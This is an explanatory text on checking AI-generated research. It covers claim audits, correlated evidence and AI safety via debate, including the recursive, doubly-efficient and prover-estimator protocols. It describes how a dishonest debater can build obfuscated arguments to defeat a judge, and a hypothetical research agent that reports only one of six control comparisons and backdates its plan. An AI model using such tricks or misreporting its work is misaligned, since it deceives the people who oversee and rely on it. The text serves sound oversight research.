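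Wang and colleagues audited the work of four AI research systems, including their own, on three research tasks to see how common drift is. For each claim, they checked whether it matched its cited sources, whether the code matched the described method, and whether the experiments supported the conclusion. Of the 706 checks, they confirmed a mismatch in 17 and could not decide 198 because the records were insufficient.

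GPT-6 Astra then searched more widely for evidence on the 198 undecided checks. It found support in 135, a mismatch in 35 and no answer in 28. Missing records had hidden about twice as many mismatches as the first audit confirmed, but most of the undecided claims were supported. The provenance program showed the same pattern. The audit is weaker evidence about which system is best, because each system made different claims and the researchers had built one of the four.

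### Small doubts that add up

Under the weakest-link rule, whether a claim is accepted depends only on its worst step, regardless of how many steps there are. Suppose an agent argues that a mutation causes a disease through a chain of 20 steps, from the altered protein to the patient's symptoms. Each step has a 98% chance of holding, independently of the others. The probability that all 20 hold is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. But every step is above a threshold of 90%, so the rule accepts the claim. With 35 such steps, the argument would be more likely to fail than to hold, and the rule would still accept it.

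Strictly, 67% is the probability that the argument holds. The claim may be somewhat more likely, because the mutation could still cause the disease in some other way.

The figure also depends on the steps failing independently. If all the doubts come from a single source, such as one unreliable instrument, the steps are either all correct or all wrong, and the whole argument is 98% likely to hold. If no two steps can fail together, the probability is 60%.

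One solution is to raise the threshold for each step. But for a 20-step argument to be 90% likely, each step has to be about 99.5% likely, and few judges can tell 99.5% from 98%. Another solution is to multiply the credences instead of taking the lowest. This works only if the credences are accurate, because multiplying 20 of them compounds the small errors in each, and the judges in Ought's experiment disagreed widely about the same steps.

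### Evidence that shares an assumption

Independent studies that agree are much stronger evidence than any one of them, but they may all depend on the same assumption.

Suppose ten studies test a claim, and all ten are positive. Each study has a 0.9 probability of being positive if the claim is true and a 0.3 probability if it is false. A positive result is therefore three times as likely if the claim is true, so each study has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. If the studies are independent, the ratios multiply, and the ten together give 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Someone who initially thought the claim 1% likely should now be about 99.8% sure of it.

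Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same measuring method, and that there is a 20% chance that the method is faulty. If it is, each study has a 0.9 probability of being positive whether or not the claim is true. The calculation becomes:

- **If the claim is true**, the probability of ten positive results is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349, whether or not the method works.
- **If the claim is false**, the probability is 0.8 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.0697. Almost all of this comes from the second term, the case where the method is faulty.
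- **The likelihood ratio** is 0.349 / 0.0697, or about 5.

The person who started at 1% should now be only about 5% sure. More studies of the same kind would hardly help:

| Positive studies | Likelihood ratio if the method certainly works | Likelihood ratio with a 20% chance that it is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 27 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 243 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 5.0 |

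The ratio can't rise above 1 / 0.2 = 5, however many studies there are. Adding one positive study of the same quality would triple it to 15 if that study used a different method without the shared weakness.

This can happen even if none of the ten studies contains a mistake, because the error is in treating them as independent. A judge who checked them one at a time could correctly find that each had followed its method and reported its result accurately.

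In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that such errors are a serious problem for AI-generated research. Their main concern is research on whether future AI systems are safe. They imagine an agent that writes ten papers, each giving evidence that the next AI model does not secretly pursue its own goals. If all ten papers assume the same wrong theory of how AI models behave, they can all be wrong.

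AI agents can share errors in more ways than human researchers can. Copies of one AI model have the same weights (the numbers set during training), and agents trained in the same way may inherit the same biases. Human reviewers also share biases, and whole fields share methods and concepts. Some of the resulting connections between papers are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique. Others may involve a whole group of papers even though no two of them look related.

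According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing methods of scalable oversight can split a scientific claim into smaller questions but have no good way to combine the answers. Combining them is simple when the argument is deductive. With scientific evidence, however, each answer is a probability, and the right way to combine the probabilities depends on how the pieces of evidence are related. Debate in its original form has the same problem, because it also breaks a claim down into a deductive argument.

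Reviewers could try to avoid the difficulty by having an agent pick out the few papers that matter most, but they would then have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues also mention that Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record which pieces of evidence depend on which others, might help.

They present an argument rather than an experiment, and it doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable. They want researchers to develop new methods for correlated evidence, among other projects. As the ten-study example shows, the arithmetic is easy once somebody has identified the shared assumption and estimated how likely it is to fail. But the answer depends almost entirely on that estimate. If the chance of a faulty method were 1% instead of 20%, the ten studies would give a ratio of about 100 instead of 5. The judge can't get the estimate from any individual study, and can't make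 one at all for an assumption that nobody has noticed.

### Valid arguments and false premises

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. A valid argument can still have false premises, and logic alone usually can't reveal them.

Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, could argue that light is a wave, that every wave travels through a medium, and that light therefore travels through a medium, which they called the luminiferous aether. The argument is valid, and a proof checker such as Lean would have accepted it if someone had entered the premises as axioms. The second premise was plausible because sound and water waves need a medium, but it is false because light does not. Bowkis and colleagues use the aether as an example of a whole field misjudging its evidence. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's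 special relativity in 1905.

In AI-generated research, the doubtful premise is often that the mathematics describes the program that ran. Wang and colleagues examined a claim that a neural network's solution was exactly zero at the edges of a square, as the problem required. One term of the formula used sine functions, and the other contained the factor x(1 − x)y(1 − y), which is zero whenever x or y is 0 or 1. The mathematics was correct, but the result files pointed to different versions of the code, and no record showed that the completed runs had used the version with this formula. Wang and colleagues therefore left the claim unverified.

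A formal statement can also be true and proved but not be what the scientist meant. "The solution is exactly zero at the edges" is true of this formula even if the network is untrained and its values inside the square are nonsense. A scientist who wants to know whether the solution is accurate needs a different theorem. A statistician may want to know whether a method gives good estimates in a trial of 200 patients, but prove only that its estimates approach the true value as the number of patients grows without limit. Lean can check either proof, but the statistician has to notice that the theorem doesn't cover the trial.

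### What a better claim tree would catch

A defender of step-by-step review can reply that these are failures of particular trees. If a tree leaves out whether a quotation is relevant or whether the evidence is complete, its author can add a step that says so, and a judge can then rule on it. Most of the errors have an obvious step or rule of this kind:

| Error | What the organiser could add | What could still get through |
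|---|---|---|
| Missing results | A step claiming that the tree includes every relevant run | Runs that nobody recorded |
| Cancelled quotation | A step claiming that the rest of the source does not change the meaning | Context spread over more text than one judge reads |
| Misattributed number | A step claiming that the number comes from the run described | A correct number from a badly designed experiment |
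| Claim drift | A step claiming that the tested code is the method described | Changes that left no record |
| Accumulated doubt | A rule that multiplies the credences | Inaccurate credences |
| Shared assumption | A step claiming that the studies cannot all fail for the same reason | Assumptions that nobody has noticed |
| False premise | A step claiming that the premise is true of the world | Premises that need a new measurement |
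| Wrong formal statement | A step claiming that the formal statement matches the intended one | Mismatches that the judge lacks the expertise to see |

Some evidence supports this reply. Zheng and colleagues found that fact-by-fact checkers missed shuffled events, so they built one that also checks the order, and it did more than 8% better than the earlier methods. The provenance checker, also an added step, catches most of the misattributed numbers that a simple search accepts.

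Both additions work because the judge knows where to look. A judge can decide whether a number came from a particular run by comparing the sentence with the records of that run. But deciding whether a tree is complete requires searching everything outside it, which splitting the claim into steps was supposed to make unnecessary. It is easy to write the step "nothing relevant is missing", but a judge who sees only that step has no good way to assess it.

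Relevance is difficult to check because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, some of the smaller questions will still need judgment. Experts may disagree, for example, about how far experimental results from one AI model apply to another. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting a question is still useful as long as each smaller question is easier to judge than the original, but it is unknown whether this holds for hard research questions.

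Better trees would probably catch many misattributed numbers and cases of claim drift if agents keep good records. They would help less with omissions and shared assumptions. Someone who has read the whole record and has a reason to look for faults can find those more easily. Even that reader may miss a false premise about the world, because exposing it can take a new experiment.

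## How a debate between two AI models is meant to expose a mistake

In a debate, a second AI model reads the whole record and is rewarded for persuading the judge that the first model is wrong. The judge then rules, ideally on a point small enough to check directly.

### The original protocol

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method while working at OpenAI. Christiano had been looking for ways to break hard questions into easier ones, and Irving told Quanta Magazine, for *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, that debate "became a variant of that scheme". The basic game has five parts:

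1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner. A typical instruction is to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing.
5. The game is zero-sum, which means that whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

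Because the reward is zero-sum, neither debater gains by leaving the other's mistakes unchallenged. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but a judge who can't recognise honesty directly might reward two models for telling the same consistent lie.

The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A false account of an experiment has to fit the code, the logs and the data, but an opponent needs to find only one place where it doesn't. If this is true, lying usually loses, and developers could train a model to be honest through self-play. Copies of the model would debate each other many times, and training would strengthen whatever wins, which should be honesty. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds for a given kind of question and judge.

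Debate was meant mainly as a training method. A model trained this way could later answer questions without debate, but checking a finished paper requires running the debate.

A debater can win by refuting one argument and ignoring nine good ones, whereas a speaker in a debating society would lose marks for leaving the nine unanswered. Letting one refutation decide the debate would be unfair to a case built from many weak pieces of evidence, so the debaters must then state how confident they are in each piece. An opponent can attack a weak piece only if the debater who presented it overstated its strength.

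A debater also may not change its answer midway. In the paper's example, one debater recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the first debater had switched to Hawaii instead of raising the passport, it would have lost, because it would have given up on Alaska. A judge who decided before hearing about the express service would have chosen wrongly, so the exchange continues until one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind.

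Language models were too weak to debate in 2018, so the first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen pixels and was right 59.4% of the time. Two debaters saw the whole image. One named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing six pixels in total to the judge. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%, counting an image as correct only if the true digit beat all nine false ones. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

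Much of the gain came from making the liar name a digit in advance. When the liar could adapt its claim during the game, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games. The debaters' task was also easier than arguing about a paper. They could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them, and they picked their moves with a search program that could consult the judge.

### Discussion among models without a judge

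Many papers use the name "multi-agent debate" for a different method. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) distinguishes debate for oversight, in which a judge uses competing arguments to assess an answer, from debate that models use to improve their joint answer. This reference calls the second kind multi-agent discussion. In the version that *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) formalises, several copies of a model answer a question separately, read one another's answers, revise their own for a few rounds, and then take a majority vote. No copy is rewarded for finding a fault, so a copy that has the right answer may change it to match the others.

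Voting alone can work very well. *Debate or Vote* (2025) proves that if each model is even slightly more likely to give the right answer than any other answer, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. But this requires the models to make their mistakes independently, and discussion makes their mistakes less independent. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared the votes of three agents before and after discussion. Accuracy improved little, while the agents more often agreed unanimously on a wrong answer and became much more likely to fail together. Their votes after a discussion are therefore correlated evidence, and counting the agents who agree overstates its strength.

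### Narrowing the dispute to one point

A research paper contains too much for a short exchange to cover, so a debate about one has to narrow down. In recursive debate, a defender argues for the claim and a challenger argues against it:

1. The defender splits the claim into subclaims that together support it.
2. The challenger picks the subclaim it wants to attack.
3. The defender splits that subclaim in the same way, and the challenger picks again.
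4. When the disputed point is small enough, the judge checks it. Whoever is right about that point wins the whole debate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. One model has written a large change to a program, and a second claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The second disputes one step, which calls a library (ready-made code that the program relies on). The first cites the library's documentation, and the second answers that the live system runs a different version from the one documented. The judge can settle the debate by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the change.

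Debate can greatly reduce how much the judge has to check. With ten subclaims per level and four levels, a claim tree has 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 end points, and the judge checks only one. To check everything, the judge would have to assess all 10,000 and the 1,111 steps that connect them to the main claim. If a single end point is false, a random spot check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it, while a challenger that knows where it is can reach it in four choices.

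One check can replace many because the opposing debater chooses it by looking for a flaw. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes described one debater as holding a tree in its head while the other walks down it looking for a flawed leaf. If a capable opponent has done its best to find a flaw and the leaf it ends at is sound, the judge has reason to trust the rest of the tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player.

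### What an opponent adds to step-by-step review

Debate has the same origins as step-by-step review. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes debate as closely related to factored cognition. The main difference from step-by-step review is that a debater gains from finding a bad step.

The opponent in Ought's film-review experiment could attach only short quotes, so it could not point out that none of the subclaims linked the reviewer's excitement to the film's political statement. A challenger in a debate could have said this in its own words.

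A challenger can also cite evidence that the tree leaves out. If an agent reports only the best of 20 training runs, a challenger that has read the logs can win by mentioning the other 19.

Sometimes the fault is in how the defender split the claim. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and found that a dishonest one could offer subclaims that were each correct but misleading together. The honest debater had to pick one to attack, and none was wrong. Barnes and Christiano therefore added to every round the question of which answer is better, given everything both sides have said in that round. The honest debater can choose to argue about that question instead of a subclaim.

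Debate also changes how a judge's errors add up. Under the weakest-link rule, every extra step gives the judge another chance to reject a correct claim. In a recursive debate, the judge rules only once, so a judge who wrongly rejects one sound step in ten might still accept a correct claim nine times out of ten. That figure is probably too optimistic, because a dishonest challenger would steer the debate towards the step the judge is most likely to get wrong.

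It is less clear how much an opponent helps when the evidence is correlated. The opponent could point out that ten studies share one measuring method, but the judge would still have to decide how much weight to give the ten together. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarise the combined evidence and the other dispute any part of the summary. They expect this to work when the pieces combine by a simple operation such as addition, and are unsure about other cases.

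### A debate about a drug

Suppose a research agent analyses hospital records and reports that a drug shortens hospital stays for pneumonia by two days. The drug and all the figures here are invented. The defender supports the claim with four subclaims:

1. Patients who received the drug stayed six days on average.
2. Patients in the control group, who did not receive it, stayed eight days on average.
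3. The two groups were similar in age and in how ill they were on arrival.
4. If the drug did nothing, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

The paper omits that the agent compared the treated patients with six possible control groups, such as patients from the previous winter and patients at a nearby hospital. Five comparisons showed almost no difference, and the agent reported only the sixth. The first three subclaims are true, and the usual formula does give less than 5% for the fourth, so a judge who sees one step at a time would probably accept all four.

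The challenger has read the agent's files. It would lose a dispute over the averages, which the defender can prove from the records, so it attacks the fourth subclaim. The 5% figure assumes that the agent chose its control group before seeing any results, but a log shows that it ran all six comparisons at 14:02. This exposes the flaw because no step in the tree mentions the other five comparisons. If the drug did nothing and the six comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would fall below the 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The real chance is probably somewhat lower because all six use the same treated patients.

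The defender replies that the choice only looks suspicious, and supports this with two subclaims, that the analysis plan names this control group and that the agent wrote that part of the plan before running the comparisons. The challenger accepts the first subclaim and disputes the second. The file's history shows that the agent added the control group to the plan at 15:40.

The judge can now rule for the challenger just by comparing 14:02 with 15:40, which takes no knowledge of pneumonia. The judge doesn't need to work out why the order matters, because the defender conceded that it does by arguing that the plan came first.

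The verdict shows that the paper's evidence does not support its claim. The drug might still work, though the five unreported comparisons are a reason for doubt. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) mention a very similar fault, in which an agent calculates statistics for hundreds of subgroups and then analyses the most surprising one. They use it as an example of something a research agent should know to avoid even if its instructions don't mention it.

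The same rules are meant to protect sound papers. If the agent had settled on its control group in the morning and the challenger claimed otherwise, the defender could point to the file's history and win the debate.

But if neither debater has information about the other five comparisons, perhaps because the agent never logged them, the challenger can't cite them, the defender wins, and the debate ends in a false acceptance. A debate can reveal only information that at least one debater has or can infer. Both debaters might also have access to the log and fail to mention it, if they are copies of a model that doesn't flag choosing a control group late as a problem.

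Debate has a partial safeguard for cases where records are missing. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater that successfully argues that nobody can settle the question. The challenger could argue that no record shows when the agent chose its control group, and a judge who expects such records could refuse to accept the claim. If the judge doesn't insist on them, revealing the error would probably take a trial with new patients.

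### Formats that researchers use

Researchers have changed the original game in several ways, mostly in who decides what each model argues for.

| Format | Who argues | Who decides the positions |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Two debaters | Each debater chooses its own answer |
| Assigned sides | Two debaters | The experimenter gives one the right answer and the other a wrong one |
| Open debate | Two debaters | One chooses its answer, and the other has to oppose it |
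| Proposer and critic | The model that produced the work, and a critic | The proposer defends its work, and the critic agrees or disagrees |
| Consultancy | One consultant | The experimenter assigns the wrong answer half the time |
| Open consultancy | One consultant | The consultant chooses its answer |

Most experiments assign the sides so that researchers can count how often the correct side wins. But one model then has to argue for an answer it might not otherwise give. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) told each debater to keep to a consistent line of reasoning, because they feared that two models trained to be truthful might otherwise end up arguing for the same position in different words.

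The order of speaking may matter too. If the debaters take turns, the second can answer the first's closing argument without facing a reply. If they speak simultaneously, neither sees the other's statement until both have finished the round. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tried both in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* and found no significant difference. They also introduced open debate, in which a model starts from the answer it prefers. They consider this closer to how developers would use debate in practice.

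The proposer-critic format suits research papers best, because the work already exists and the question is whether to accept it. In the version used in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic may agree with the proposer, and both can win or both can lose. Because this game is not zero-sum, a critic that finds nothing wrong has no need to invent a fault. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses a short training sequence of solution, critique, rebuttal and verdict.

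Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. The consultant's assigned answer is wrong half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) introduced consultancy to measure what an opposing debater contributes. Its consultants could write twice as much per round as each debater, so judges read the same amount of argument in both formats. Consultancy imitates a bad case of training on human ratings, in which people can't tell true answers from false ones and the model learns only to sound right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

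Consultancy is easy to beat, however, because half of the consultants argue for a false answer and nobody contradicts them. A judge may do worse with a consultant than with no help at all. Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline for this reason, and also compare debate with a judge who answers alone. Elasky and colleagues prefer open consultancy, in which the model defends its own answer, because it removes the critic without assigning the model a false answer to defend.

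### What debate could achieve with perfect play

Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about how much a limited judge could decide with the help of two perfect debaters. The judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube.

With a single helper, such a judge can decide questions whose "yes" answers come with evidence that is quick to check. Computer scientists call this class NP. A filled-in sudoku grid, for example, is quick to check even if the puzzle was hard to solve. Now add an opponent. If the defender makes a statement x and the challenger replies with y, the defender can win on a question q exactly when

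∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

where H is the judge's verdict and 1 means "yes". In words, there is some statement x that the judge will accept whatever the challenger replies. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers every question in PSPACE. This is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP and, most computer scientists believe, much harder questions as well, such as who wins a board game of limited length under perfect play.

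For example, suppose the defender claims that there are 79,000 prime numbers below one million, when there are really 78,498. It must give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and the two counts must add up to 79,000. At least one count must be wrong, so the challenger picks a half with a wrong count and the defender has to split that half again. After 20 rounds, a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge only has to check the addition in each round and test one number, instead of testing a million.

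The judge may not need to read most of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit of size s can compute the answer to a yes-or-no question, a suitable debate lets the judge decide the answer by reading at most log(s) + 3 bits of the transcript. For a circuit with a million gates, that is about 23 bits.

Irving and colleagues call the link to real debates an analogy, because the theorem makes assumptions that real debates may not meet:

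- **The judge makes no mistakes.** Human judges tend to favour conclusions they already believe. They may also struggle with a technical argument even if each step is simple.
- **The question has an exact answer.** "Is this number prime?" qualifies. "Is this evidence convincing?" may not.
- **The judge can check the final point.** Two models can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin. In a debate about a paper, the logs have to be genuine.
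- **The debaters play perfectly.** They find the best move at every turn, however much computing that takes.

Randomness also makes scientific claims harder to debate. Two models can debate a long simulation by halving it repeatedly, like the range of primes, until they find a single step they disagree about. But if every step includes random noise, a dishonest defender can choose noise that looks plausible at each step and still leads to an extremely unlikely result. Fixing the random seed in advance solves this in theory, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real models could learn to play the resulting game.

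For training to work, the debaters have to be about equally strong, or the stronger one may tell lies that the weaker can't refute. Irving and colleagues therefore suggest using copies of one model. Training also has to settle on honest play. It could instead cycle between honesty and lying, because once both models are honest, they could lose the ability to catch lies and then be beaten by a copy that starts lying again.

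The assumption that debaters play perfectly has caused the most trouble. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters with limited computing power could still verify very large arguments by working through only the disputed parts. They now think this was too optimistic, because a dishonest debater can build an obfuscated argument, in which the honest debater knows there is a flaw but can't find it.

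## Arguments too long to refute, and debate rules designed to stop them

A challenger in a recursive debate has to know which subclaim to attack. Barnes and Christiano ran debates about physics problems between human debaters and found that a dishonest debater could often make this impossible with an obfuscated argument. They found no remedy for such arguments, though they had already found remedies for simpler tricks. For example, if a debater made a vague statement and later reinterpreted it, the opponent could question a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement. With AI debaters, a saved copy of the model would take the teammate's place.

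### How an obfuscated argument works

The dishonest defender splits a false claim into many plausible subclaims so that at least one is false but neither debater can tell which. Suppose there are 100 subclaims, one is false, and the judge can check only one. A challenger who has to guess finds the flaw 1% of the time. In the other 99% of debates, the judge checks a true subclaim and the defender wins. Questioning the defender doesn't help, because the defender doesn't know where the flaw is either.

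Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is far too hard for either debater. The defender claims that it has no prime factors and splits this into two subclaims, that it has none below some number X and that it has none above X. At least one subclaim must be false, but a challenger who could always identify a false one could also factor the number.

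There is a general recipe for building such arguments. To defend a false claim F, the defender picks a statement A that neither side can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false. It then asserts two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two assertions is false. If A is false, it is the first. If A is true, it is the second, because F is false. The defender can split each assertion the same way, using new statements that nobody can settle, to get four assertions, then eight, and so on. After seven rounds there are 128 assertions, and only one of them is false.

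The dishonest debater could use a looser version of this method on every physics problem that Barnes and Christiano studied. They saw no easy way to find the flaws without checking every part of the argument. But they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, and a handful of physics problems can't show how often AI models would argue like this.

### Why "there is a flaw somewhere" is not enough

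The challenger could admit that it can't locate the flaw but insist that there is one. However, a dishonest challenger can say the same about a correct argument with 100 steps. The judge then has to either accept the objection and reject every long argument, or ignore it and accept every obfuscated one.

Checking a few steps of a long argument hardly helps. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and the judge thinks it equally likely that all of them are correct and that exactly one is wrong. After checking one step and finding it correct, the judge should be 50.3% sure that the whole argument is correct. This rises to 67% after 50 correct steps and 91% after 90.

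A judge cannot reject an argument just because it is long and intricate, as obfuscated arguments are, because honest ones often are too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of an honest argument for each of two of their physics problems, and these partial arguments already had 20 to 30 parts. The judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident to rule correctly on the smallest parts. The judge also cannot reject an argument because it differs from the debater's real reasons. An expert may trust an answer because of experience with hundreds of similar problems, and then has to construct a different, longer argument for a layperson.

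An honest defender could get around this problem by convincing the judge that a capable challenger would have found a flaw if there were one. This is possible for the proof that RSA-2048 is not prime, because following the proof is much easier than factoring the number, so Barnes and Christiano don't expect the RSA example itself to cause trouble in a real debate. An honest challenger can also get around the problem if it has a short disproof that the judge can check in full. For example, if a paper reports more patients than the hospital admitted, the judge can reject the number without finding the faulty line of code.

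Barnes and Christiano conclude that without such a shortcut, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite a few flaws. They think many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind. Most protocols proposed since then are designed to make one of these conditions hold.

### Doubly-efficient debate

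Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, stop splitting the claim level by level:

1. The defender writes out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge.
2. The challenger reads all of it and names one step as wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

This defeats obfuscation because the challenger can check the steps in order. In a 100-step argument, it finds the false step after at most 100 checks. Under the protocol, an honest debater has to do only slightly more work than the argument takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is.

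People don't always agree, so in another version the defender estimates how likely a person is to accept each step. In the paper's example, a researcher asks for a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) of whether caffeine helps students learn. The defender leaves out one study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would see a clear flaw in its methods. If the challenger disputes the estimate, human raters look at the study, and the defender wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

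This version requires that small errors in the estimates have only a small effect on the conclusion. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final verdict must shift by at most Kδ, where K measures how sensitive the argument is. With K = 2, for example, shifting the answer probabilities by up to one percentage point can shift the verdict's probability by at most two.

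The number of ratings needed for the disputed step grows with K², so for an argument with 10,000 steps, the method saves work only if K is well below 100. The theorem describes how the number of ratings grows, but the method is not practical as stated, because the constants in the paper imply about 20 million ratings even when K is 1.

A meta-analysis that pools many studies could plausibly have a small K, but a long chain of inferences usually wouldn't, because small doubts about each link add up. The size of K for typical research papers is unknown.

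An agent can realistically write out every step of the computational part of its paper if it keeps the code, logs and intermediate files, which already record those steps. Writing out every step of the interpretation is much harder. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write down an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) adds that the version of an argument a human can judge may be far too long for an AI model to produce, even if the model's own version is short. The debaters also have to predict human judgments very accurately, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues say may be more than they can do.

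### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues go back to splitting claims but no longer require the opponent to find the flaw. The prover defends an answer, and the estimator only has to say how likely each claim is:

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives its probability.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
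3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. If these imply a different probability for the claim above, the prover gains points for having named the right direction and loses points for the wrong one.
5. The prover picks a subclaim, and the debate continues with that one.
6. At the lowest level, a human judge rules on the claim, and the ruling takes the place of the estimator's next set of probabilities.

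In the last step, the prover's reward is a × (v − p), where p is the estimator's probability and v is 1 if the judge finds the claim true and 0 if not. The prover sets a to +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" or 0 for "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

For the false claim with 100 subclaims, the estimator can assign the main claim a probability of zero and each subclaim a probability of 99%, on the assumption that exactly one subclaim is wrong and each is equally likely to be the wrong one. If the prover says "too low" about a subclaim, it gains 0.01 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. The expected gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0. Saying "too high" also has an expected gain of zero. A prover that doesn't know which subclaim is wrong therefore gains nothing by hiding the flaw.

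#### The stability condition

A dishonest estimator could give the same answer when all 100 subclaims are true. The honest prover would say "too low", the judge would confirm the subclaim, and the prover would gain only 0.01. The estimator would lose almost nothing by denying a true claim.

To prevent this, the protocol requires stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being answered wrongly. If ρ is low, nobody can overturn the conclusion without being noticeably wrong about the subclaims. The table gives the smallest possible ρ for four arguments, three of them about whether most of 99 studies support a drug.

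| What the claim rests on | Subclaims that must be wrong to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All of 100 subclaims being true | 1 of 100 | 100 |
| 50 of 99 studies supporting the drug | 1 of 50 | 50 |
| 66 of 99 studies supporting the drug | 17 of 66 | 3.9 |
| 90 of 99 studies supporting the drug | 41 of 90 | 2.2 |

To deny the majority, an estimator has to claim that at least 17 of the 66 supporting studies are wrong. This lowers the average probability across all 66 from 100% to 74% or less. An honest prover can pick one of the 66, say "too low" and gain about 0.26, 26 times as much as in the argument with 100 necessary subclaims.

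#### What the theorem guarantees

If the argument is ρ-stable and has d levels below the main claim, and the prover can answer every subclaim correctly, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does. For any prover, honest or not, some estimator with comparable computing power limits the average reward to roughly 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, so the prover does best by answering correctly.

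The limit on dishonest provers holds even if their arguments are unstable. Instability can make an honest prover lose, so the protocol risks false rejections rather than false acceptances.

The guarantee has several gaps:

- It holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular paper.
- The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but constructs it using the true answers. It doesn't show that training would find one.
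- The bound on the estimator's computing cost includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per level. This is 32,768 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten, so splitting a claim into 100 at once is out of the question.

The first version of the main theorem was also wrong, because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three researchers who later joined the project found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

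Whether a scientific argument is stable depends on how its evidence fits together. A review of many studies is stable if a clear majority of them agree, but a long mathematical proof is not, because one bad step can break it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. A single experimental paper is often more like a proof than a review, since a bug in how the agent prepared its data can invalidate every result. Short arguments are less of a problem, because a claim that needs all four of its subclaims has a ρ of only 4. No one knows how many real papers have stable arguments.

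### Rejecting sensitive arguments

Li and colleagues use the same measure in a simpler protocol, published in October 2026. The defender splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The challenger then calculates ρ. If ρ exceeds an agreed limit, the defender loses immediately. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that subclaim until a human judge rules on the last one.

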